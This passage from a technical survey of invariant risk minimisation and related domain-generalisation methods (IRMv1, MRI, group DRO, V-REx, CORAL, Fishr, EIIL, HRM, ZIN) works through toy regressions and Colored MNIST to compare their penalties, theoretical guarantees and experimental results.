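Kamath and colleagues show that it does. They reduce Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour. Both inputs and the label are either +1 or −1. The shape differs from the label in 10% of examples. The colour differs from it in 20% and 25% of examples in the two training environments and in 90% in the test environment. The table gives each predictor's loss, which is half the squared error, and its output when the shape is +1. Flipping the signs of both inputs flips the sign of the output, so the outputs for a shape of −1 are omitted.

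| Predictor | Output, colour +1 | Output, colour −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, infinite λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The IRMv1 solution depends on colour even more than the ERM solution does. When its output is 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second, so full IRM rules it out. But in each environment, the outputs of 0.29 are too low and the outputs of 0.96 are slightly too high. Their effects on the derivative cancel exactly, so no multiplier other than 1 would lower the loss. This predictor has a lower training loss than the invariant one, so IRMv1 selects it.

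Adding more environments of the same kind does not solve the problem. The derivative is a linear function of the rate at which colour disagrees with the label, so if it is zero at two rates, it is zero at every rate. IRMv1 produces the same predictor no matter how many environments with rates below 0.28 the researcher adds.

All three predictors decide between the two labels by shape, so their accuracy is 90% in every environment, including the test. The failure is misplaced confidence, which accuracy does not measure. In neural networks trained on the corresponding coloured images, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so the failure was milder in practice than in theory. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows a more serious failure in another model of classification, where, under mild conditions, a predictor that uses only spurious features satisfies the IRM constraint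 and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, propose a repair. They trace the fault to the fact that IRMv1 never compares environments with each other. It compares each one with a reference value, and once the test is a single multiplier, that reference value itself varies between environments. Their method, MRI, reverses the conditioning and requires the average output for each label, E[Φ(X) | Y], to be the same in every environment. The practical version compares a single number directly across environments:

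E[Φ(X) · Y] is the same in every environment

For the IRMv1 solution in the table, this number is 0.70 in the first environment and 0.67 in the second, so the solution fails the MRI condition. Any output of this mirror-image form that depends on colour also fails it. Huh and Baidya prove that, for linear predictors, the condition removes every spurious feature if there are enough environments and they differ in suitable ways.

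In experiments, MRI's advantage over IRMv1 depended on how the networks were trained. One task used images made of two overlaid wave patterns, a coarse one with a stable relation to the label and a fine one with a spurious relation. With the usual penalty, IRMv1 had a test accuracy of 52% and MRI 85%, close to the 86% of a network trained without the spurious correlation. Enforcing the constraints with a more stable optimisation technique raised IRMv1's accuracy to 77%. On Colored MNIST, that technique gave similar accuracies, 66% for IRMv1 and 65% for MRI, but test losses of 0.69 and 0.64. A model that gives every image a 50% probability also has a loss of 0.69. So some of IRMv1's poor results are due to optimisation, and it can reach a respectable accuracy even when its loss is no better than that of a constant 50% prediction.

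MRI requires the distributions of the label and the stable features to be the same in every environment, but in the regression example they differ. The average of output times label is s · (v1 + 2·v2), which is the same at s = 10 and s = 20 only if v1 = −2·v2, and the best predictor that meets this condition always outputs 0. MRI therefore discards X1, although IRMv1 solves the same example. It could discard good features for the same reason when, for example, the mix of patients differs between hospitals.

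### Other quantities to make equal

Several other methods add a different penalty to the average risk or replace the average. The formulas here follow the versions that Wang, He and Cui (2026) implemented for the comparison in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest risk in any training environment:

minimise max_e R_e

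During training, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives each environment a weight and increases the weights of those with high risk. It aims to reduce the risk in the environment where it is highest, so it doesn't require risk or any other quantity to be equal across environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that minimising the largest risk across environments amounts to reweighting the environments. It is equivalent to minimising a number M while keeping the risk R_e in every environment e at or below M. The standard conditions for constrained optimisation then imply that, for some non-negative weights q_e, the gradient of Σ_e q_e·R_e is zero at the solution. The solution is thus a stationary point of a weighted average of the risks, and when the risks are convex, ERM on a different mixture of the same environments would find it. This remains true if one first subtracts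 a baseline from each risk to allow for differences in noise.

In the regression, any mixture of the two environments acts like a single environment with s between 10 and 20, so the weight on X2 is always between 0.91 and 0.95. Group DRO puts all its weight on the environment with s = 20, because that environment is noisier. Subtracting the variance of Y from each risk moves all of that weight to the environment with s = 10. Neither version brings the weight on X2 close to zero. Group DRO is a reasonable choice when future conditions will be mixtures of those in the training data, but it offers no protection when X2 changes in a new way.

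V-REx penalises differences between the risks:

minimise (average of R_e) + λ · (variance of R_e across environments)

Equalising risk across environments is a mistake when some environments are inherently noisier than others. In the regression, the correct rule, "predict X1", has risks of 10 and 20, so V-REx penalises it. The rule "predict X2" has a risk of exactly 1 in both environments, and it is the only linear rule with equal risks. As the penalty weight λ grows, V-REx converges on the spurious feature.

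Favouring predictors with equal risks across environments can also help. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two invariant predictors. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The other has a slightly lower loss in the training environments, but its loss rises to nearly 0.50 in others. IRM picks the second because its training loss is lower, while a strong enough preference for equal risks would favour the first.

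CORAL compares the features themselves. It penalises the squared differences between the environments' feature covariances, and a common variant adds the squared differences between their feature means:

minimise (average of R_e) + λ · (average over pairs of environments of ‖mean_e − mean_f‖² + ‖cov_e − cov_f‖²)

Adversarial methods such as DANN have a similar aim. They train a second network to predict the environment from the features, and train the first network to produce features that make this prediction fail. If this succeeds completely, the whole distribution of the features is the same in every environment.

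Such matching goes wrong when the stable feature itself varies. Every non-zero linear combination of X1 and X2 has a larger variance at s = 20 than at s = 10, so an exact match of the covariances leaves the zero feature. The frequency of the labels can also vary. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a label that is 1 for half the cases in one environment and for 90% in another. If the features have the same distribution in both, the classifier predicts 1 equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect in the first environment then has an accuracy of at most 60% in the second. (The paper says 20%, apparently by mistake.)

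Matching can also fail to remove a spurious feature. In Colored MNIST, the relation between colour and label changes between environments, but roughly half the images in each environment are red. The distribution of colour on its own is therefore the same everywhere, and a penalty on differences in means does not discourage the network from using it.

Some adversarial methods match the distribution of the features across environments separately for each label. Arjovsky and colleagues say that this could solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, but would fail if the distribution of the digits differed between environments. MRI relies on a weaker form of this matching condition and has the same limitation.

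Fishr compares gradients. For each training example, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights, then takes the variance of these gradients within each environment:

minimise (average of R_e) + λ · (variance across environments of the within-environment gradient variance, averaged over the weights)

The gradient of the squared error is the prediction error times the feature, so its variance depends on both the noise and the spread of the feature. If either changes between environments, Fishr penalises even a correct predictor.

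The table compares two rules in the regression, "predict X1" and "predict X2". Each pair of numbers gives the value at s = 10 and at s = 20. IRMv1 requires its derivative to be zero, while the other penalties only require the two numbers to match.

| Quantity | Method | "Predict X1" | "Predict X2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the risk with respect to the multiplier | IRMv1 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
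| Risk | V-REx | 10 and 20 | 1 and 1 |
| Variance of the feature | CORAL | 10 and 20 | 21 and 41 |
| Variance of the gradients | Fishr | 400 and 1,600 | 88 and 168 |
| Average of output times label | MRI | 10 and 20 | 20 and 40 |

In the regression, only the IRMv1 penalty is zero for the correct rule. The regression is hard for the other penalties because its noise and its stable feature both change across environments, and Arjovsky and colleagues designed it to illustrate the need for IRM. In Colored MNIST, the digits, label frequencies and label noise are the same in every environment, so a rule based on shape would satisfy all five conditions. Good results on Colored MNIST are therefore little help in choosing which quantity to equalise when the environments are different hospitals or countries.

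### Removing a spurious feature or only shrinking its weight

Even a penalty on the right quantity may not fully remove the spurious feature, as with IRMv1 in the regression. Wang and colleagues study how the weight on such a feature changes as λ increases. They borrow from Landau's theory of phase transitions, which describes how magnetisation appears or vanishes at a critical temperature. They derive their main result from a model with a single feature X.

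The representation multiplies X by w and the classifier multiplies the result by θ, so the feature's total weight in the prediction is β = wθ. Training minimises

−a·β + (m/2)·β² + (μ/2)·(w² + θ²) + penalty

where a is the average of X times Y, m is the average of X², and μ is the strength of weight decay, the usual small penalty on large weights. For a spurious feature, a is positive in the training data, so using it lowers the error. The penalty takes one of two forms, with γ measuring how much the feature varies between environments:

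(λγ/2)·w², on the representation  
(λγ/2)·β², on the final prediction

The difference appears when β is close to zero. The gain from using the feature is then a·β, which is proportional to β. With the first form, the cheapest way to divide β between w and θ costs √(μ(μ + λγ)) · β, which is also proportional to β. Once λ is large enough, the cost exceeds the gain even for the smallest β, and the best weight is exactly zero. This happens at

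λ = (a²/μ − μ)/γ

With the second form, the penalty is proportional to β². For any λ, the penalty is less than the gain when β is small enough, so some of the feature always remains. (Weight decay by itself removes the feature if a is below μ.) The table gives β for one of the paper's settings (a = 0.5, m = 2.25, γ = 1 and μ = 0.2).

| λ | Penalty on the representation | Penalty on the prediction |
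|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

Wang and colleagues then expand each established penalty around zero weight to see which form it resembles. Matching feature means removes a feature at a finite λ, and so does the variant of CORAL that matches both means and covariances. Fishr, V-REx and the variant of CORAL that matches covariances alone only shrink the feature's weight, though the V-REx result assumes that a model with zero output has the same risk in every environment. IRMv1 also shrinks the weight, but its higher-order terms can make the weight fall abruptly or rise again as λ grows. With Group DRO, the spurious feature's weight tends to level off before reaching zero. Results from adversarial training vary widely between random starts.

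The threshold goes to infinity as the weight decay μ goes to zero, so it takes both penalties to remove a feature. The threshold also differs between features. A stable feature with a small γ survives up to a much higher λ, so a range of λ can remove the spurious feature and keep the stable one. In practice, γ has to be estimated from samples, and chance differences make a stable feature look slightly unstable. At λ = 100, the resulting accidental penalty on the stable feature was 14 times as strong as the weight decay with 256 examples per environment, and about a quarter as strong with 8,192.

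In the one-feature model, experiments closely matched the predicted thresholds and weights. In small networks with one to three hidden layers of 32 units, the removing and shrinking penalties still behaved differently from each other, but the penalty strengths at which their effects appeared changed with the architecture.

The most realistic test used MNIST digits with 25% label noise and a bright marker in the corner as the spurious feature. The marker agreed with the label about 85% of the time in training and 15% in the test. Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In one version, all four training environments contained the same digit images and differed only in the markers. ERM had a test AUC of 0.215. At selected strengths, matching means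 reached 0.734, CORAL with means 0.731, and V-REx and Fishr both 0.735. With all four methods, adding or removing the marker changed the output by at most about 1% as much as it did in the ERM network. Shrinking a feature therefore worked as well as removing it in this test, where the marker could only be present or absent. It would not work as well in the regression, where X2 can take any value.

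In the other version, each environment had its own digit images, closely matched to those in the others. V-REx then reached a test AUC of only 0.545 and Fishr 0.552 at the strengths the paper reports for this version, and the networks tended to lose the shape of the digit along with the marker. Each environment also had a quarter as many training images as before, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the different digits and how much from the smaller samples. This version is more relevant because real environments almost never contain the same images.

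The networks in the MNIST experiments had two hidden layers of 390 units and took 14 by 14 pixel images. The marker's frequency also differed between the environments by design, which gave mean matching a difference to detect. The theory describes features whose weights are already close to zero at the end of training. It does not cover how a large network discovers features, and the higher-order terms it omits can dominate when λ is large. Its classification of penalties is a useful guide to the effect of increasing λ, but there is no evidence yet that it predicts the behaviour of large pretrained models.

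## How many environments are needed and how much they must differ

Two environments were enough to single out X1 in the running regression example, which has only one spurious feature. With several spurious features, a learner can find a combination that looks stable because their changes cancel. Each new environment exposes some of these combinations. Theorems for linear models address how many environments are needed to expose them all.

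### Counting environments in the linear case

Arjovsky and colleagues consider a target Y that depends linearly on hidden stable variables, plus noise. The learner observes d inputs, which are linear mixtures of the stable variables and some spurious ones. The representation Φ is a matrix of rank r, so it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs and discards the remaining d − r dimensions. Their theorem says that a predictor that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in every environment if the training environments are in "linear general position" and there are at least

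d − r + d/r

of them. For d = 10 and r = 5, this gives 7.

To see where the formula comes from, let x be the difference between the learned weights and the correct ones. Each environment e then produces a vector of d numbers:

q_e = E[X·Xᵀ]·x − E[X·noise]

Up to a constant factor, q_e is the gradient of the squared error in environment e with respect to the input weights. IRM requires that no change to the weights on the kept features would reduce the error in any training environment, so Φ must map every q_e to zero. But Φ can map at most d − r independent vectors to zero. Under linear general position, the q_e from the training environments span more than d − r dimensions for any non-zero x, so a wrong predictor can't satisfy IRM's condition in all of them.

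Each additional environment normally contributes a vector in a new direction, which removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions. The first d − r vectors can fill the discarded space. Each later vector must satisfy r equations to fit into the same space, and a wrong predictor has d adjustable numbers in x that can be chosen to satisfy them. Using up this freedom therefore takes about d/r further environments. With seven environments in the example, there are ten equations for ten unknowns, which can still leave isolated wrong solutions. An eighth environment should remove them, and the definition of general position does require strictly more than d − r + d/r environments, although the theorem says "at least".

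A copy of an existing environment adds no new direction. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that such degenerate cases have probability zero if the environments vary at random, so in theory even small differences help.

The formula often overestimates how many environments are needed. It gives three for the running regression, where two are enough. The paper's larger versions of the regression have 20 input dimensions, 10 of them causal, so the formula gives 12 for a representation that keeps the causal ones, but IRMv1 did well with three. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that two environments can be enough in some problems because only the correct features can have the same relation to the label in both.

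For images, the formula can require hundreds of environments. If a 28 by 28 pixel image depends on ten underlying features, d is 784 and r is at most 10, so the formula gives at least 852. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski make this criticism in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, and also point out that the theorem doesn't determine the rank of the solution to IRM's objective.

### A threshold set by the number of spurious features

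Rosenfeld and colleagues replace the number of inputs with the number of spurious features, d_e. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and every feature is Gaussian with a mean that changes sign with the label. The means and variances of the stable features are the same in every environment, while those of the spurious features can change. The learner sees a function of all the features and has unlimited data from E environments.

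If that function is linear, the best invariant predictor is the solution to IRM's objective exactly when

E > d_e

For five stable and five spurious features, this means six environments, slightly fewer than Arjovsky and colleagues' formula requires. The result also shows that below this threshold, IRM selects a predictor that uses spurious features over the best invariant one, as long as the spurious averages are linearly independent. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem did not cover what happens with too few environments.

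A case with two spurious features illustrates why. Suppose each has noise of variance 1, and their averages for positive examples are 1 and 2 in one environment and 2 and 1 in another. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has an average of 3 and the same noise in both environments. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both, so it satisfies IRM's condition. If a third environment had both averages equal to 1, no weighted combination of the two features, including the sum, would satisfy it in all three.

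The sum can also look much more accurate than the stable features. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the stable features alone give 84% accuracy. The sum alone gives 98% in the first two environments, but its accuracy drops to 2% if the averages then change to −1 and −2. In the toy examples that Rosenfeld and colleagues computed, a predictor like this, using only spurious features, kept its advantage until the number of environments reached roughly the number of spurious features minus the number of stable ones.

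Their result for nonlinear functions is more pessimistic. When there are many spurious features, nearly all the training examples lie within a set of balls around the averages for each environment and label. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features inside these balls and all the features outside them, as ERM would. When the noise has variance 1, the fraction of training examples outside the balls is at most

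exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

where ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. With 1,000 spurious features and ε = 1.5, that is about 3 in 100 trillion. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, so the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant, and no realistic dataset would contain an example that shows otherwise.

In a new environment whose averages are far from those of every training environment, most examples fall outside the balls. Suppose there are ten training environments, and the new averages are about four times as far from the old ones as a typical example is from its own average. The predictor then behaves like ERM on all but about one in 2,000 examples. If the relation between the spurious features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor's error exceeds 97%.

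The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but training may never find it, because almost nothing in the data favours learning this switch between features. It still shows that a low penalty on the training data can't guarantee good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. IRMv1's success on Colored MNIST doesn't contradict this, because the test images have the same two colours as the training images. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the problem would disappear if the training environments covered the whole range of possible conditions, but ERM or group DRO could then be expected to do just as well.

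### Guarantees for environments drawn at random

The number of environments needed also depends on which future environments the guarantee has to cover. Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, assume that the training and test environments come from the same random process, which applies interventions to a linear structural equation model. They ask only for approximate invariance and allow a probability δ′ that it fails in the new environment. They prove that a number of environments proportional to

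n⁴/δ′

is sufficient, where n is the number of input variables.

For ten variables and a 10% chance of failure, this is 100,000 times an unspecified constant, so the general bound is of little practical use. The bound is more useful when the interventions affect only a small, fixed set of variables. If they set these variables to chosen values, the required number of environments doesn't depend on n. The same is true if they only change how strongly the causes of these variables affect them, provided each variable has few direct causes.

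The proof doesn't require linear general position. It also allows for coincidences, such as two causal effects that cancel in every training environment, making an incomplete set of causes look sufficient. If they cancel throughout a large random sample of environments, they will probably cancel in the next one too. The guarantee doesn't cover environments that the random process would not produce, such as one where somebody sets X2 to one million for the first time.

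All these results assume that some relation to the label is stable. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) studies what happens without that assumption. Suppose hospitals disagree about how to diagnose each of m types of case, and the aim is to find the diagnosis most hospitals would give. Unlimited data from one hospital reveal exactly how that hospital diagnoses each type, but learning the majority view requires data from many hospitals.

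They prove that, for any learning algorithm, there is a distribution of environments for which the expected excess error, compared with the best possible classifier, is at least

c · min((m − 1)/(E·h), √((m − 1)/E))

where c is a constant and h is the guaranteed size of the majority. For example, h = 0.2 means that the environments split at least 60 to 40. If the split may be nearly even, halving the error takes four times as many environments. With a clear majority and many environments already, it takes twice as many. In either case, the number grows as a power of 1/error, and collecting more data within each environment doesn't remove the requirement.

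The running regression avoids this limit because the average of Y given X1 never changes. Colored MNIST also has a stable relation between shape and label, so Wang, Wu and Zhang go too far in claiming that their theorem predicts the failure of future algorithms on it. The theorem assumes at least as many training environments as the classifier's VC dimension (a measure of how many different labellings it can fit), but Colored MNIST has only two. It further assumes that test environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, while the Colored MNIST test reverses the relation between colour and label.

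Accuracy did rise with the number of environments in their experiments. They generated versions of Colored MNIST that differed in the probability that colour disagrees with the label. This probability was drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each training environment and was 0.5 in the test environment. ERM's test accuracy was 67.0% with four training environments, 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192, close to the 75% that a perfect shape rule would reach. IRM's accuracy was 55.0% with four environments and 72.9% with 192.

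But adding environments also changed how well colour predicts the label in the pooled data. The average of four random probabilities can easily be 0.35 or 0.65, so colour still helps. With 192, the average is almost certainly close to 0.5, so colour is nearly useless and relying on it would barely lower the training error that ERM minimises. The amount of training data also grew, because each environment contained about 7,000 images.

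### Whether larger differences help

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that the size of the differences between training environments also matters, and that large differences help even ERM. They trained networks on the usual Colored MNIST, where colour agrees with the label in 90% of examples in one training environment and 80% in the other, and on a version that lowers the 80% to 50%. Both versions used the usual test environment.

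ERM's test accuracy was 28.3% with the smaller difference between training environments and 49.5% with the larger one. Zheng and Teng swapped the colours in the test images to measure how much the networks relied on colour. For images with 90% agreement, the swap changed ERM's accuracy by 55 percentage points after training with the smaller difference and by 33 after training with the larger one.

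However, the larger difference also made colour a weaker predictor on average. Agreement in the pooled data fell from 85% to 70%, below the 75% accuracy of a perfect shape rule. In further experiments, Zheng and Teng kept the first environment at 90% and lowered the second in steps from 80% to 45%. The average also fell at every step, so these runs can't separate the two explanations either.

ERM doesn't need a separate experiment because it doesn't use environment labels. Pooling equal amounts of data with 90% and 50% agreement gives the same distribution as pooling two sets with 70% agreement each. ERM should therefore learn the same predictor in both cases, even though the environments differ greatly in the first and not at all in the second.

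The same is true in the running regression. If the noise in Y has variance 1 in every environment and only the noise in X2 differs between environments, ERM's weight on X2 is 1/(1 + the average variance of the noise in X2).

| Variance of X2's noise in the two environments | Difference | ERM's weight on X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 and 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 0.17 |
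| 1 and 9 | 8 | 0.17 |

Zheng and Teng also ran a regression experiment of this type, comparing three environments with variances from 1 to 3 against thirty with variances from 1 to 30. The average variance rises from 2 to 15.5, which is enough by itself to lower ERM's weight on the spurious feature from 0.33 to 0.06.

Their theorems don't support the claim either. One of them states an upper bound on the fraction of environments in which a predictor is far from the correct rule, and this bound falls as α, the maximum permitted divergence between environments, rises. But the proof treats the lower bound on error from Fano's lemma as an upper bound. Also, because α is only a maximum, raising it would improve the supposed guarantee without any change in the data.

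Methods that use environment labels are a different matter, because they compare the environments. In the Colored MNIST experiment, IRM's test accuracy rose from 15.2% with the smaller difference to 57.4% with the larger one. It was below ERM in the first case and above it in the second. This suggests that IRM made some use of the difference, though the average changed in these runs too. (The networks used default settings and a tenth of the MNIST images, which may be why IRM did so much worse at the smaller difference than in the original experiment.)

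Larger differences are also easier to detect with limited data, which theorems that assume unlimited data don't take into account. Suppose an analyst wants the estimated weights on X2 in two environments to differ by three standard errors. If the noise in X2 has variance 1 in one environment and 1.1 in the other, the true weights are 0.50 and 0.48, and the analyst needs about 7,900 examples from each. If the variances are 1 and 3, the weights are 0.50 and 0.25, and about 63 examples from each are enough.

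### Guarantees with few samples

Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, considers training on E environments with N examples each and a penalty on complex predictors. The analysis is based on stability: how much a predictor's average training loss changes if somebody replaces the data from one environment. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound on the loss in new environments is

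training loss + β · √(ln(1/δ)/(2EN)) + 2√2 · M · D

where β measures the instability, M is the largest possible loss, and D is the average distance between the training and test environments, defined as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Zheng derives a limit on β that falls as the complexity penalty increases, and concludes that small datasets call for a stronger penalty.

The middle term needs caution because its proof rescales the deviation in the loss by the number of examples without rescaling β to match. Applying the same inequality without the rescaling gives β · √(E · ln(1/δ)/2), so the term depends less favourably on the sample size than the paper states, unless β itself shrinks quickly.

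Training can't reduce the last term, because the learner has no data from the test environments. That term also makes the guarantee informative only for mild shifts, at best. If the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error, the term exceeds 1 once D passes 0.35, and D can be as high as 0.83. For the original Colored MNIST environments, D is about 0.57 and the term is 1.6, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%. The guarantee would also be the same for any kind of difference that produced the same D.

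### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench* (2022), distinguish between two ways in which environments can differ. Correlation shift is a change in how features relate to labels. Diversity shift is the appearance of features not seen in training. To measure them, they consider the features z that don't determine the label and compare their distribution p in training with their distribution q in the test:

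diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz  
correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

S contains the feature values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T contains those that occur in both. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either distribution. Both measures range from 0 to 1. The definitions assume that each label is equally frequent in training and test.

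In Colored MNIST, each of the two colours appears in half the training images and half the test images, so the diversity shift in colour is 0. The label agrees with the colour in 85% of the pooled training images and 10% of the test images. The probability of each label given the colour therefore changes by 0.75, and the correlation shift is 0.75. If all the test digits were blue, no colour would occur in both sets, so the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift 0.

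Training environments that differ in how often red goes with one label can teach a network to ignore the difference between red and green. They don't show what the network will do with blue, because no penalty is computed on a blue image. The predictor in Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear counterexample fails for the same reason, because the test examples fall where there were almost no training data.

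Training on photographs, paintings and sketches may help a network cope with a new style, but not with a cow on sand if the training images show cows only on grass.

For real data, the relevant features are unknown, so *OoD-Bench* trains a network to tell training examples from test examples and estimates both shifts from the features the network learns. Most of the datasets it examines show mainly one of the two shifts. *OoD-Bench* also finds a noticeable correlation shift between ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-V2, a newer version whose pictures look much the same to a person.

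The researchers then compared ERM with 15 other methods, scoring each method on whether it was clearly better or worse than ERM on each dataset. No method had a positive total on both the four datasets with mainly diversity shift and the three with mainly correlation shift. IRM reached 60.2% on Colored MNIST, where ERM had 29.9%, but IRM averaged 70.3% on the diversity-shift datasets, against 70.5% for ERM. IRM's advantage under correlation shift came mostly from Colored MNIST. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, IRM had 85.4% and ERM 87.2%. On NICO, which shows animals and vehicles in different contexts, IRM had 73.3% and ERM 72.1%.

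## Learning when the environments are not recorded

IRM, group DRO and other methods that compare environments need a record of which environment each training example came from. Many datasets lack this record because the people who compiled them merged several sources without keeping track of them. Some methods therefore try to divide the pooled data into useful environments automatically. The pooled inputs and labels don't determine which division is right, so each of these methods also relies on an assumption or on extra information.

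### Splits that don't help

A random split is useless because its halves are alike, and splitting on the label can make the stable correlation look unstable, as the earlier split by the sign of Y showed. Splitting on an effect of the label can do the same. Suppose we split the data from the running regression with s = 10 by the sign of X2. Among examples with X1 close to zero, the average of Y is about zero overall, but about 2.4 in the half where X2 is positive and −2.4 in the other half, so a method that looks for a stable relation between X1 and Y won't find one.

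Splitting on X1 does no harm, but it doesn't help. Y still equals X1 plus noise in both halves, but the best predictor from both inputs also keeps the same weights, 0.09 and 0.91. No split that depends only on the inputs can change the relation between the label and the complete set of inputs, so IRM would not rule out the predictor that ERM learns. A useful split has to combine the inputs and the label in the right way, or use information from outside both.

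### Splitting the data by a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, combine the inputs and the label by looking at where an ordinary model goes wrong. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model violate invariance as much as possible.
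3. Keep the resulting environments fixed and train a new model on them with IRM or group DRO.

The second step measures the violation with the IRMv1 penalty, which is based on how the loss in an environment changes when all the predictions are multiplied by a number slightly above 1. In a two-class problem with cross-entropy loss, this multiplication lowers the loss on examples the reference model gets right and raises it on those it gets wrong, so the two effects cancel if an environment contains both. The penalty is therefore largest when one environment contains the correctly classified examples and the other contains the mistakes.

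In Colored MNIST, an ERM model relies on colour, which agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training images. The ideal split puts these images in one environment and the remaining 15% in the other. Colour then agrees with the label 100% of the time in the first and 0% in the second, compared with 80% and 90% in the original environments. Shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both new environments.

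EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. Creager and colleagues also tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. On the worst combination of bird and background, accuracy was 60.3% for ERM, 78.7% for EIIL and 84.6% for Group DRO, which used the true groups. On this dataset, a partly trained reference model worked better than a fully trained one, possibly because networks learn the background early in training.

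EIIL depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the proportion of flipped labels in Colored MNIST, which is normally 25%. When fewer than 10% of labels are flipped, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so a reference model trained with ERM learns shape. EIIL then separates the images where shape and label agree from those where they don't, which makes shape look unstable and colour look stable. At these noise levels, EIIL generalised poorly, although ERM did well. With a reference model hand-coded to use colour, EIIL did well at every noise level, but writing such a model requires knowing in advance that colour is spurious.

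### Alternating between clustering and invariant learning

EIIL infers the environments once, so a poor reference model can spoil everything that follows. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, propose a method (HRM) that revises the environments as it learns which inputs are stable. It repeats two steps:

1. Fit several regressions of the label on the inputs currently considered spurious, and assign each example, with some probability, to the regressions that predict its label well. These clusters become the environments.
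2. Train a predictor across the clusters, with one penalty on the number of inputs it uses and another on differences between the clusters' loss gradients. Any inputs it drops become the spurious inputs in the next round.

In the first round, the method clusters on all the inputs because it has not yet identified which are spurious. In later rounds, it leaves out the inputs that appear stable. These inputs should have the same relation to the label in every cluster, so including them makes the clusters harder to tell apart.

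Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated data with ten inputs, one of them spurious. They took 95% of the 2,000 training examples from an environment where the spurious input had a strong positive relation to the label, and 5% from one where the relation was negative. They then measured the error in ten test environments, where the relation ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

| Method | Receives environment labels? | Average error | Error in the worst environment |
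|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 0.510 | 0.608 |
| EIIL | no | 0.507 | 0.613 |
| IRM | yes | 0.456 | 0.472 |
| HRM, one round | no | 0.488 | 0.577 |
| HRM | no | 0.449 | 0.465 |

Repeating the steps accounted for most of HRM's improvement over ERM. HRM did slightly better than IRM, even though IRM received the true environments. This can happen because recorded environments may be too coarse. In one example in the paper, each photograph of a cat or dog has a background and a photographer's signature. In both recorded environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass, but the signatures are swapped between the environments. Comparing the two environments therefore rules out the signature as a cue but not the background. Splitting each environment into photographs with typical and untypical backgrounds would rule out both.

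HRM assumes that the label's relation to the spurious inputs differs more between the hidden sources than its relation to the stable inputs does. The simulation satisfies this assumption by design. The version tested selects among given inputs, as ICP does, so it can't build features from pixels. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) keeps HRM's alternation but uses a neural network to infer the environments.

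### Two worlds with the same pooled data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that no method can find the stable features from pooled inputs and labels without further assumptions. Their argument uses two versions of Colored MNIST. In the first, the usual version, shape is the stable feature. In the second, colour is the stable feature and agrees with the label 85% of the time in both training environments, while shape agrees 80% in one and 70% in the other.

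After pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% in both versions. The combinations match too:

| Which features agree with the label | Share of the pooled data in either version |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

The pooled data are the same in both versions, so an algorithm that receives only these data will learn the same rule from both. A rule that uses colour can fail in the first version when conditions change, and one that uses shape can fail in the second. Lin and colleagues prove that for any pooled distribution, another process generates the same data but has different stable features.

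They then trained several methods on both versions. In the test data, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Receives environment labels? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

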